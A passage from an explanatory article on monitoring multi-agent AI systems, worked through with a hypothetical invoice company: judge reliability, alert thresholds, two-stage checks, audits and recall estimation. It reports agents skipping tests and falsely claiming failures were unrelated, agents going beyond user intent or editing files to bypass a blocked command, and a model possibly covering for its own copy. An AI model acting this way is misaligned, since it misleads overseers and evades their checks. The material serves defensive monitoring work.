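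The two results are hard to compare because F1, unlike kappa, doesn't correct for chance. In the debate study, one broad category, failure to recover from a mistake, applied to 94.9% of the failed debates. A program that gave all of the failed debates this label without reading any would have a precision of 94.9% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 0.97. A high average score can therefore hide poor results on rare labels. The invoice company's most serious failures are rare, so it should report precision and recall for each label separately.

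An accurate label can also be useless as an alarm. The same study labelled 500 successful debates with instructions that did not reveal the outcome, and 91.2% contained at least one error. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. Agents kept a wrong framing of the question in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones, so that label would make a much better alarm. Hiding the outcome mattered because a judge told that a run failed can plausibly blame almost any mistake.

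For the invoice company, a more relevant label is whether an agent invented a value. Sun and colleagues used a judge for this question in their puzzle study, where agreement among four experts was only 0.398. The judge's agreement with the experts' majority was 0.707. A majority evens out differences in strictness, so an individual expert would probably also agree with it more than with a single colleague, and the higher figure doesn't show that the judge is better than an expert. It does suggest that a judge can apply a reasonable middle standard to a question on which people disagree.

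### What makes judges unreliable

Long inputs are a problem even when they fit within the model's limit. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, the share of failures in which the judge found the right step fell almost to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. The position of the mistake could matter too. Chen and colleagues tested three systems, and in one of them, Magentic-One, the judge found the right step in 52% of failures that began in the last third of a run, but only 8% of those that began in the first third. The other two systems showed no such pattern. Early mistakes may look reasonable until their consequences appear, as the match with order 7731 did.

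A judge that can't handle a long log may still return a confident answer. In the trading firm, the single judge running on GPT-OSS 120B gave nearly the same answer in all 17 trials of each planted fault. It blamed the fundamentals analyst in 68 of the 85 runs where that analyst was not at fault. A company can test for this problem by planting faults in different agents and checking that the judge's answer changes. Shorter extracts also help, provided they include the evidence.

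Judges can also be too lenient, because the transcript usually contains the agent's own account of what it did, and a judge can mistake a fluent explanation for evidence. In the 8,600 sessions, agents that skipped tests often claimed that the failures were old or unrelated to their changes, but seldom checked. The researchers therefore told the judge to disregard an agent's claim that a check didn't apply. But their second model argued the agent's side in every severe case. Another model could usefully argue against the agent in a sample of runs that the judge passed.

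A judge's sympathy is especially risky when an agent appears to be doing its job. In the trading firm, one researcher agent was supposed to argue for buying a stock, but a planted fault made it undermine that case while appearing to make it. The full voting procedure identified this fault in 3 of 51 runs, and the single judge almost never did.

Judges and agents built on the same model may make the same mistakes. If a model treats Hartwell Supplies and Hartwell Services as one firm when it matches invoices, it may do so again when it judges the match. Adding judges helps only if their errors differ. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of serious failures. If their misses are unrelated, all three miss the same failure 0.8% of the time, or about once every five days at the invoice company. If they always miss the same failures, the company still misses five a day.

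The rehabilitation clinic shows that all the agents in a group can miss the same thing. In 50 runs, a parent who had pressed the staff for more treatment was partly or wholly at fault. Agents running on GPT-OSS 20B never identified the parent, those on GPT-OSS 120B did so in 5 runs, and those on DeepSeek did so in 31. The choice of model doesn't fully explain the misses, because a single judge on GPT-OSS 120B did better than the group in several of these scenarios.

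OpenAI uses its newest models to monitor one another, but a model might deliberately overlook misconduct by a copy of itself. The company also runs older models as monitors. A judge from another developer would be more independent, but using one would mean sending that developer the transcripts, including the private information in them.

Some judgements depend on being able to read an agent's reasoning. In the coding sessions, the clearest evidence that an agent knew it was breaking a rule was often its own chain of thought, where it described the rule and then decided to ignore it. Without that text, the same action could look like a misunderstanding. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, was harder to monitor. The supplier criterion would still work on such a model, because it only compares a search result with a message.

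## Setting alarms: false alarms against missed failures

In the company's test, the language-model judge caught 48 of 60 unsupported matches and wrongly flagged 7 of 140 other runs, so 87% of its 55 alerts were right. If it had the same recall and false-alarm rate for serious failures in live traffic, more than 99% of its alerts would be wrong, because serious failures make up only 0.05% of live runs, while unsupported matches made up 30% of the test runs.

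### Why most alerts are false

Precision follows from recall, the false-alarm rate and the base rate:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate))

Suppose a monitor has 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. It catches 20 of the day's 25 serious failures and flags about 500 of the 49,975 sound runs, so only 3.8% of its 520 alerts are real. Reading them all at 15 minutes each would take 130 hours, but the four reviewers can spend a combined 24 hours a day on review.

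The table keeps recall at 80% and changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms a day | All alerts | Share that are real | Hours to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,499 | 2,519 | 0.8% | 630 |
| 1% | 500 | 520 | 3.8% | 130 |
| 0.1% | 50 | 70 | 29% | 17.5 |
| 0.04% | 20 | 40 | 50% | 10 |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the reviewers can read every alert and still have time for 26 other runs. Better recall would hardly improve precision. With a 1% false-alarm rate, even a monitor that caught all 25 failures would raise 525 alerts, of which 4.8% would be real.

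Computer security has had this problem for decades. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) credits Axelsson with showing that even a very accurate detector floods its users with false alarms when real attacks are rare.

The company can measure a false-alarm rate of 0.1% on live traffic, but not on 140 test runs. If it runs the monitor for a day without acting on the alerts, the number of alerts divided by the day's 50,000 runs will be close to the false-alarm rate, because almost every run is sound. The company still has to estimate recall separately.

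### Moving the threshold

Many monitors give each run a score, and the company chooses the threshold above which a score raises an alert. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it usually means missing some real failures too, because the scores of sound and failed runs overlap. For example, an honest supplier that trades under two unrelated names may look more suspicious than Hartwell Supplies, whose name nearly matches the one on the order.

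Here are invented figures for the monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate, which it has at a threshold of 80.

| Threshold | Failures caught, out of 25 | Recall | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23 | 92% | 5% | 2,522 | 0.9% |
| 80 | 20 | 80% | 1% | 520 | 3.8% |
| 90 | 15 | 60% | 0.3% | 165 | 9.1% |
| 95 | 10 | 40% | 0.1% | 60 | 17% |

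A stricter threshold lowers the false-alarm rate to 0.1% but halves recall. To reach 0.1% and keep recall at 80%, the company needs a better monitor.

The stricter threshold may still be the right choice. If the company keeps the threshold at 80 and its reviewers read a random 96 of the 520 alerts, they will find about four of the 20 real failures. At a threshold of 95, they can read all 60 alerts and find ten. Reading the 96 highest-scoring runs would find about 12.

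Faster reviews also help. A judge that quotes its evidence might let a reviewer settle an alert in three minutes, and the team could then handle 480 a day. But a reviewer who reads only the quoted evidence will miss anything else that went wrong in the run.

### When a review is worth its cost

A review is worth doing if the loss it can be expected to avert is greater than its cost. If p is the probability that the run contains a failure, the rule is:

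review if p > cost of a review ÷ loss the review would avert

Suppose a review takes 15 minutes at $80 an hour, so it costs $20, and catching a failure averts a loss of $2,000. The cut-off is 20 ÷ 2,000 = 1%. If the company has already sent the money and can recover only half of it, the review averts a loss of $1,000 and the cut-off rises to 2%.

The rule applies to each run, so the average precision of all the alerts can be misleading. At a threshold of 60, 0.9% of alerts are real failures, just below the cut-off. But lowering the threshold from 80 to 60 adds 2,002 alerts, of which only three (0.15%) are real failures. Reading those alerts would cost about $40,000 and prevent $6,000 in losses. Lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 adds 355 alerts, of which five (1.4%) are real failures. Reading those would cost $7,100 and prevent $10,000 in losses. A threshold of about 80 is therefore reasonable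 at these costs.

The reviewers can't read 520 alerts a day, though. If they read only the 96 highest-scoring runs, the last ones they read score between 90 and 95, and 4.8% of the runs in that range are failures. Their limited time therefore raises the cut-off from a 1% failure rate to about 5%.

Another reviewer would cost $480 a day and could read the next 24 alerts, which contain 1.1 failures on average. Reading them would avert about $2,300 in losses a day. On these figures, the company should keep hiring until it has about 22 reviewers, enough to read all 520 alerts.

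Payments also differ in size, so the reviewers should rank alerts by expected loss instead of by probability alone. A 2% chance of losing $50,000 is an expected loss of $1,000, while a 10% chance of losing $500 is an expected loss of $50.

All of this requires probabilities, and a judge's score of 90 doesn't mean a run has a 90% chance of having failed. The company has to work out from past reviews what share of runs with similar scores failed. With so few failures a day, that takes weeks of records.

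### Several monitors on one run

Suppose each of the five agents has its own monitor with a 0.1% false-alarm rate, and an alert from any of them sends the run to a reviewer. If the monitors' errors are independent, the chance that a sound run raises at least one alert is:

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵ = 0.499%

That gives about 250 false alarms a day, compared with 50 from a single monitor. With 50 agents, there would be about 2,400.

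The worst realistic case for false alarms is that the monitors make their mistakes independently. But a badly scanned invoice might confuse all five agents and set off all five monitors together. If the monitors always made their mistakes on the same runs, and the company grouped alerts by run, there would be only 50 false alarms. The true number is probably between 50 and 250, and the company can count it directly.

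Adding more agent-level monitors won't help catch a failure that is visible only across agents. Suppose an invoice is for 4,180 Canadian dollars. The intake agent passes on the amount without the currency, and the payment agent pays it in US dollars. The company overpays, but neither agent's monitor raises an alarm because both agents followed their instructions. A single check that compares the invoice with the transfer would catch the error and add only its own false alarms.

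Anthropic faced a similar gap in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that when a lead agent gives a sub-agent a task, the task appears in the sub-agent's transcript as the user's request. A monitor reading only that transcript would see an authorised task, even if the user had never asked for it. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the hand-over, where the monitor can still see what the user wanted. It also checks the sub-agent's actions before the result goes back to the lead agent, in case something the sub-agent read has hijacked it.

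Independent errors become an advantage when an alert requires two monitors to agree. Suppose two monitors read whole runs, each with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate. If their errors are independent, both flag 64% of failures and 0.01% of sound runs, which gives 16 real alerts and 5 false ones a day. If their errors are identical, the company still gets 520 alerts a day, 500 of them false.

Monitors that use different evidence are more likely to make different errors. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested classifiers that detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into giving harmful information. Some were separate language models that read the conversation. Another was a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers the protected model produces internally as it writes. The errors of the probe and a separate model were more independent than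 those of two separate models, and averaging the probe's score with a separate model's score worked better than using either alone.

### A cheap check before an expensive one

Reading every run in full would cost the invoice company $5,000 a day in model fees. The company could save most of that with two-stage monitoring, which applies a cheap check to every run and an expensive check only to the runs that the cheap one flags.

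Suppose a cheap judge reads a 2,000-token extract from every run, for $100 a day. The company sets a low threshold, so the judge catches 23 of the 25 failures and flags 5% of sound runs. An expensive judge then reads the 2,522 flagged runs in full, for about $252. It confirms 20 of the 23 failures but also wrongly confirms 2% of the false alarms.

| | Failures still flagged | Sound runs still flagged | Model cost |
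|---|---|---|---|
| After the cheap check | 23 of 25 | 2,499 | $100 |
| After the expensive check | 20 of 25 | 50 | $252 |

In one setup that reaches a 0.1% false-alarm rate at 80% recall, the reviewers get 70 alerts a day and the company pays $352 in model fees.

Overall recall is the cheap check's recall multiplied by the share of its catches that the expensive judge confirms, here 92% × 87% = 80%. It can't exceed the cheap check's recall, because failures that the cheap check misses, two in this case, never reach the expensive judge. If the cheap check had counted tool errors, the Hartwell run would never have reached a judge.

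The lightweight first check should therefore have high recall, even if it raises many false alarms, because a false alarm at this stage only triggers another check. Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers work this way, and their overhead fell from about 23% to 1%. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the new system also refuses fewer harmless queries, 0.05% instead of 0.38%.

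Two-stage checking accounts for only part of the saving in compute. Cunningham and colleagues first built a single classifier that read both sides of every conversation, then a two-stage version that used 5.4 times less compute. But switching to an updated classifier alone would have cut compute by a factor of three. The two-stage version was about as hard to break as the single classifier, which suggests that the first check missed few attacks.

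That cheap check was still a language model, and running it on all traffic accounted for about 77% of the system's cost. Replacing it with a probe helped cut the cost by another factor of eight. In a month of production traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to the more expensive classifier, compared with about 10% for the earlier check. If the invoice company runs its own models, it could build a similar probe but would have to train it on agents' mistakes instead of jailbreaks.

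### The classifier that approves Claude Code's actions

Claude Code used to need the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. In auto mode, a classifier decides instead. It first runs a quick yes-or-no check, without reasoning, that leans towards blocking. If this check flags the action, the same model reasons about it before deciding whether to block it.

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

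| | Harmless actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second look removed about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubled the misses. If the invoice company's expensive judge also let through about 5% of the false alarms instead of 2%, the reviewers would get nearly 140 alerts a day, more than they can read.

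The 17% is based on only 52 excessive actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some code has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the shared history.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. This prevents the agent from persuading the classifier, and prevents instructions hidden in a web page from reaching it. The design would have been poor for the Hartwell run, because the evidence was in a search result. Anthropic accepts a similar weakness: if an agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent found the job in a search or made it up.

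An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks and examined 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. The classifier missed 70% of the dangerous actions it checked and blocked 32% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues say these results don't contradict Anthropic's figures, because ordinary work contains far fewer ambiguous requests.

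The test also showed that gaps in coverage limit recall. Auto mode lets agents edit files inside a project without asking the classifier, and 37% of the actions in the test were edits of this kind. When the usual command was unavailable for a clean-up task, agents often edited files to get the same effect, and auto mode missed 93% of the dangerous actions in those tasks.

Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that designed attacks against it. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not the miss rate on real traffic.

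### What too many alerts do to people

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for attacks, have the best records of alert overload. Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, studied 115.6 million alerts from 2018 to 2022 at one centre in a US supercomputing facility. The centre averaged about 134,000 alerts a day in the first part of the period and 25,000 in the second.

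For the second part, they worked out what had caused the alerts:

| Cause | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 0.01% |
| Failed attacks | 27% |
| Correct alerts about acceptable activity | 49% |
| Unknown | 24% |

The largest group is what *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) calls benign triggers. The monitor is right about what happened, but the organisation has a good reason for it, such as a security test it arranged. The invoice company's equivalent is an alert about a supplier that really does use two names. A list of approved exceptions would remove these alerts, but improving the monitor's accuracy wouldn't. Somebody has to keep that list up to date, and staff at the supercomputing centre had not documented all of their own scanners.

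Software dealt with 45% of the alerts, which left nearly 14,000 a day for a team of nine. Real attacks were hard to pick out. In November 2021, an attacker took over a server, which then started scanning other machines. The first alert came at 3:44 am, but an analyst didn't recognise the attack until 7:11 am. That server set off 1,100 alerts, and grouping them would have given the analysts a single, very unusual item to read.

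A monitoring system can raise many alerts and still miss a large share of attacks. Of 11 successful attacks during the four years, four triggered no relevant network alert and were discovered in other ways, such as through the owners of stolen accounts.

These figures come from one centre with an unusually open network. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that alert volumes vary by orders of magnitude and cites a median of about 100 a day, which is close to the number the invoice company's reviewers can read.

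People who look at every alert may still not look carefully. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, showed them one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. Testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

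Adding the testers to the classifier would have raised the share caught only from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers stopped just six commands that the classifier allowed.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. People who click quickly also see more prompts, which could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. But Claude Code's real users approve 97% of such prompts, compared with 61% of the plans Claude presents. Plans may contain more to object to, but people may also think harder about a few large decisions than about many small ones.

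The company's reviewers have 15 minutes for each run, whereas a developer sees prompts as interruptions to other work. But reviewers can still miss failures, so overall recall is the monitor's recall multiplied by theirs. If the monitor flags 20 of 25 failures and reviewers recognise 80% of those, the company catches 16.

### Blocking an action or flagging it afterwards

Blocking a bad payment averts the whole loss, but a block also carries a different cost from an alert when it is wrong.

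A wrong block in Claude Code does little harm, because the agent receives the classifier's reason and usually finds another way to do the task. Even at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, an agent that takes 100 checked actions has about a one-in-three chance of at least one wrong block, if the errors are independent. If each one ended the session, auto mode would be unusable for long tasks. Claude Code instead lets the agent continue until the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in total, and then brings in the user.

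The invoice company could do the same by sending a suspicious match back to the matching agent. Suppose a retry costs $2 in computing and delay and always fixes the mistake. The cut-off is then 2 ÷ 2,000 = 0.1%, a tenth of the cut-off for a human review. Retries would be worthwhile even for runs that score between 60 and 80, of which 0.15% are failures. But if the agent repeats half of its mistakes, retrying a failed run averts only $1,000 on average, so the cut-off rises to 0.2% and those runs are no longer worth retrying.

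The threshold should be much higher where a wrong block does real harm. The supercomputing centre automatically blocked only traffic that matched high-confidence patterns, to avoid shutting out legitimate researchers. Even so, about 39% of the alerts it handled this way were benign triggers.

A judge that blocks actions also has less time and less evidence than one that works after the run. It has to decide while the agent waits, before the consequences exist, whereas the later judge can read the whole trace, including the consequences. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) partly addresses this by trying each command in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and giving the approving model a short report of what changed. In one case, auto mode allowed a deployment tool that the user had asked the agent to run, but the tool also overwrote source code. The approving model blocked the command because the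 sandbox report listed the overwritten file. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, which would be a noticeable delay on every step of a 24-second invoice run but a small one if the company checked only the transfer.

A sandbox wouldn't have exposed the Hartwell mistake, because a test transfer of $4,180 would have worked. The company can instead hold the payment, an option most coding agents lack. If an invoice isn't due for 30 days, waiting a day for a reviewer does almost no harm, and a review before the money leaves prevents the full $2,000 loss.

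## Estimating what the monitors miss

The invoice company's two-stage monitor raises 70 alerts a day. The reviewers read them all and find that 20 are real failures, so precision is 29%. They don't know that the monitor missed five other failures, because those are among the 49,930 runs it didn't flag.

Reported failures are a poor substitute for the missing information. Suppose 10 of the day's 25 failures are underpayments, which suppliers complain about, and 15 are payments for goods nobody ordered, which they don't. If the monitor catches all 10 underpayments and 10 of the 15 payments for unordered goods, it has flagged every reported failure. The company might conclude that recall is 100%, when it is 80%. OpenAI's coding monitor also flagged everything employees had reported, but according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet confidently measure how much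 the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

Reading every conversation can reveal defects that automated monitors miss. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied their own company's agent, which takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In 100 test conversations, the automatic quality gate raised no alerts, while a human review found 23 distinct defects. In a set of 220 conversations, the language-model judge behind the gate wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but the gate responded only to crashes and a few fixed checks, so none of the notes became an alert. A company should therefore measure recall by the alerts that reach a reviewer, not by the judge's notes.

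### Auditing runs at random

After reading the alerts, the reviewers have time for 26 more runs a day. If they draw these at random from the unflagged runs, each has a 1 in 9,986 chance of containing a missed failure, so they will find one about every 384 days.

A month of this covers 780 runs, and in about 92% of months the reviewers will find no failures. By the rule of three, finding none is compatible with a failure rate of up to 0.38% among unflagged runs, or 192 missed failures a day, so recall could be as low as 9%. If the reviewers find one failure, the estimate is 64 missed a day, which puts recall at 24%. The monthly estimate of recall will therefore be either 100% or at most 24%, never close to the true 80%. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012), a paper on document searches, warns that such estimates can be seriously biased when the target is very rare and the sample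 is small.

A low failure rate among unflagged runs can also sound more reassuring than it should. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the relationship between that rate and recall:

failure rate among unflagged runs = base rate × (1 − recall) ÷ (1 − share of runs flagged)

Here, the failure rate among unflagged runs is 0.05% × 0.2 ÷ 0.9986, or 0.01%. If the monitor were useless and flagged 70 runs at random, the rate would still be only 0.05%, so the 0.01% is low mostly because failures are rare.

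The random audit is still worth doing for more common mistakes, because it doesn't depend on assumptions about what failures look like and can find types nobody has thought of.

### Auditing risky runs more often

The company knows that some unflagged runs are riskier than others. Its cheap judge flagged 2,522 runs, and its expensive judge then cleared 2,452 of them. Three of the five missed failures are among those 2,452 runs, and the other two are among the 47,478 runs that the cheap judge passed.

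Suppose the reviewers read 20 runs a day from the smaller group and 6 from the larger one. In a year they read 9,490 runs and find nine failures, all in the smaller group. Dividing nine by 9,490 and applying that rate to all unflagged runs would give an estimate of 47 missed failures a day. That estimate is far too high, because the reviewers deliberately read more runs from the group where failures were likely.

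To correct this, they have to count each failure by the number of runs its audited run represents. In the smaller group, that number is 2,452 ÷ 20, or about 123, so nine failures represent about 1,100 a year, or three a day. In the larger group, each audited run represents 7,913 runs, so a single failure would have added almost 22 a day to the estimate. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found the same problem in reweighted estimates of how often models write faulty code. When the sampling covered failures poorly, the estimates were far too low, or far too high if one rare failure happened to appear.

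The table compares three ways to allocate the 26 daily audits. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the true figure of five missed failures a day.

| Runs read each day | Average wait for a missed failure | Standard error after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 26 from all unflagged runs | 384 days | 5.1 a day |
| 20 from the smaller group, 6 from the larger | 40 days | 6.7 a day |
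| 6 from the smaller group, 20 from the larger | 122 days | 4.0 a day |

The split that finds failures fastest gives the worst estimate because it leaves so few audits for the larger group. The second row suits a company that wants examples to learn from, and the third suits one that wants an estimate, though even that estimate is poor after a year.

*Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (Marsigli and Lopez de Haro, 2026) tested weighted audits on six datasets. The closest to the invoice company's problem was a proprietary dataset of 342,035 cases, of which the deployed model got 0.44% wrong. With 500 human labels, grouping the cases and favouring the riskier ones within each group gave about a sixth of the mean squared error of random sampling. On a small breast-cancer dataset, favouring risky cases without grouping them did slightly worse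 than random sampling. The gain depends on how well the risk scores match the real errors. The 0.44% error rate is also more than 40 times the failure rate of the invoice company's unflagged runs.

*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) points out that poor risk scores make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, because a person still decides each sampled case. This holds only if every unflagged run has some chance of being sampled. If the reviewers stopped reading the larger group altogether, reweighting could not account for the two failures in it.

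### Comparing two monitors

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. The company can do something similar with a second monitor. Suppose the reviewers confirm 20 real failures among the first monitor's alerts and 15 among the second's, with 12 in common. The second monitor caught 12 of the first one's 20, or 60%. If it catches 60% of all failures, its 15 imply a total of 25:

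total failures = found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both = 20 × 15 ÷ 12 = 25

The monitors found 23 failures between them, so both missed two. The method needs no random audit and gives the company an answer within days. But it assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to catch a failure the first caught than one the first missed.

Suppose instead that both monitors tend to miss failures on badly scanned invoices. They still catch 20 and 15 of the 25 failures, but now 14 are in common, and the formula gives 21. A complete blind spot causes a larger error. If there were another 15 failures a day that neither monitor could detect, the counts would not change, and the earlier estimate of 25 would stay the same when the true total was 40. The formula can also overestimate. If one monitor mainly catches wrong suppliers and the other wrong amounts, they might have only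 ten failures in common, the fewest possible when there are 25 in total, and the formula would give 30.

Language-model judges probably share many blind spots. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges labelled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. The panel carried about as much information as two independent judges.

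Using a second judge from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found judges from different providers about as correlated as judges from the same one. The two papers used different tasks and measures, which might explain the disagreement. Pairing a judge with a rule that compares supplier names in the database would be better than pairing it with another judge, although both the judge and the rule would miss an error in the database itself.

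The formula also needs confirmed failures. If nobody checks the alerts, two judges are generally not enough even when their errors are independent, because their unknown false-alarm rates have to be estimated too. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) shows that three judges can be enough if their errors are independent and each does better than chance.

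People can be compared in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' study of the ordering agent, two annotators separately labelled the same 80 conversations. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 in common, so the second annotator caught only about half of the defective conversations the first had found. Such misses affect every estimate that relies on human labels.

### Planting faults

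The company could also plant faults in a copy of the system that can't make payments. It would know the correct outcome in each case and could count how many of the faults the monitor flags.

Suppose the company plants 100 wrong suppliers and 100 missing currencies, and the monitor flags 90 of the wrong suppliers and 20 of the missing currencies. Recall is 90% for wrong suppliers, with a 95% interval of about 83% to 94%, and 20% for missing currencies. The company now knows to improve the missing-currency check. Finding 100 missed failures through random audits, at 26 audits a day, would have taken about a century.

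The company can combine these figures into a single recall only if it knows how common each kind of failure is. Overall recall is 76% if 80% of real failures are wrong suppliers and the rest are missing currencies, but 55% if the two are equally common. The test doesn't measure recall for any kind of failure that nobody planted.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) is a good model for how to plant errors. It tested language-model reviewers by inserting 145 errors, sorted into named subtypes, into scientific manuscripts. In one subtype, a 2.25-fold speed-up in the abstract became 2.5-fold while the results section kept the original figure. Each error contradicted something elsewhere in the text, so an attentive reader had a fair chance of finding it.

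Faults in agent runs are harder to make realistic. If the company edits the matching agent's message to name the wrong order, the agent's reasoning will still name the right one, and the monitor may catch a contradiction that real failures don't contain. It would be better to change the search results so that a similar firm comes first, and let the agent make its own mistake. The agent will sometimes notice that the first result is the wrong firm, so a person has to confirm which runs failed.

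OpenAI reported that its latest monitor had a perfect score on a test in which an agent tries to sabotage code, but it couldn't confidently measure how much the monitor missed on real traffic. Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations with data from real operation. The invoice company would do this by planting each new kind of failure that the random audit or a complaint turns up.

### Correcting the flag rate

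A company that knows its monitor's recall and false-alarm rate can work backwards from the share of runs flagged to the share that failed. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests:

failure rate = (flag rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

The single monitor with 80% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 520 of 50,000 runs, or 1.04%. The formula gives (1.04 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1) = 0.05%, which is correct.

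But if the company's tests had put the false-alarm rate at 0.9%, the formula would give 0.14 ÷ 79.1, or about 0.18%, which is 88 failures a day instead of 25. At 1.1%, the result would be negative. To measure a 1% false-alarm rate to within 0.1 percentage points, the company would need about 38,000 runs that people had confirmed as sound, and confirming them would take its four reviewers around 400 working days. It can't use the flag rate on live traffic as the false-alarm rate, because the numerator would then be zero.

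The problem arises because the failures are rare. If 10% of runs contained some less serious mistake, the same monitor would flag 8.9% of runs, and the same error in the false-alarm rate would move the estimate only from 10% to 10.1%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in both the judge's error rates and the flag rate. In one of its examples, about 200 human labels narrow the interval to 10 percentage points. An interval that wide would be useful for a common mistake, but its width is 200 times the invoice company's rate of serious failures.

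Having people confirm the alerts first works much better for rare failures. The two-stage monitor's 20 confirmed failures contain no false alarms, so the company only has to divide by recall to estimate the total, which gives 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. If recall is between 68% and 88%, the range in the judge's earlier test, the total is between 23 and 29. Even this narrow range depends on the test failures resembling the real ones.

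The assumption that error rates measured on test cases also apply elsewhere is hard to check. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan–Gladen formula to estimate how often two reviewers made similar comments on a scientific paper. GPT-5.4 had recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, but none of those test pairs came from two human reviewers. The paper describes applying the same error rates to human pairs as plausible but untested. The test labels can also be wrong, in which case the measured recall describes agreement with the annotator, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains.

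### Combining a judge with a random audit

Ameur and colleagues recommend a method that uses the judge's labels without trusting them. A statistical model turns the judge's label and other facts about each run, such as its length, into a predicted probability of failure. People then read a random sample, and their labels correct the predictions:

estimated failures = sum of all predictions + sum over audited runs of (human label − prediction) ÷ chance of being audited

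The human label is 1 for a failure and 0 for a sound run. Suppose the predictions for 1,000 runs add up to 80 failures, and reviewers read a random 100. The predictions for those 100 add up to 9, but the reviewers find 11. The predictions missed two failures in a tenth of the runs, so the correction adds 20 to the total, for an estimate of 100. Scaling up the audit alone would have given 110. The combined estimate is lower because, according to the predictions, the sample was riskier than the full set of runs.

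If the judge is inaccurate, the corrections are large and the estimate varies more. The estimate is still right on average, because the company chose the audited runs at random with known probabilities.

Ameur and colleagues compared this combined method with the Rogan–Gladen formula for estimating the success rates of four agents, in a partly simulated test repeated 250 times. When the formula used one set of judge error rates for every agent, its average estimate for the worst-affected agent was off by 24.5 percentage points. Its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 1.6% of the time, and it never ranked the four agents correctly. The combined method's average error was below 0.3 points for every agent, and its intervals contained the true rate about 94% to 95% of the time.

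This is a strong result for common outcomes, but it doesn't solve the invoice company's problem. In a harder version of the test, the method was typically off by about two percentage points when people audited 12% of the runs, which for the company would be 6,000 invoices a day. When a judge confidently passes a bad payment, the predicted probability that the payment is bad is close to zero, so nearly all the information has to come from a reviewer happening to read that run. At 26 audits a day, the wait for that is still 384 days.

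The company can use the method for more common mistakes, but it should be careful about checking the results every day and stopping when they look good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run, up to 3,000 runs. The interval contained the true rate throughout in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for repeated checking was wider, but it contained the true rate throughout in 99.5% of them.

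*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) presents methods for choosing which decisions an expert should audit. The aim is to keep the fraction of errors that escape audit below a set limit with as few audits as possible. The paper applies them to screening harmful requests, annotating text and labelling data. None of these tasks involves several agents, so the results may not carry over to invoice runs.

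### Why estimates expire

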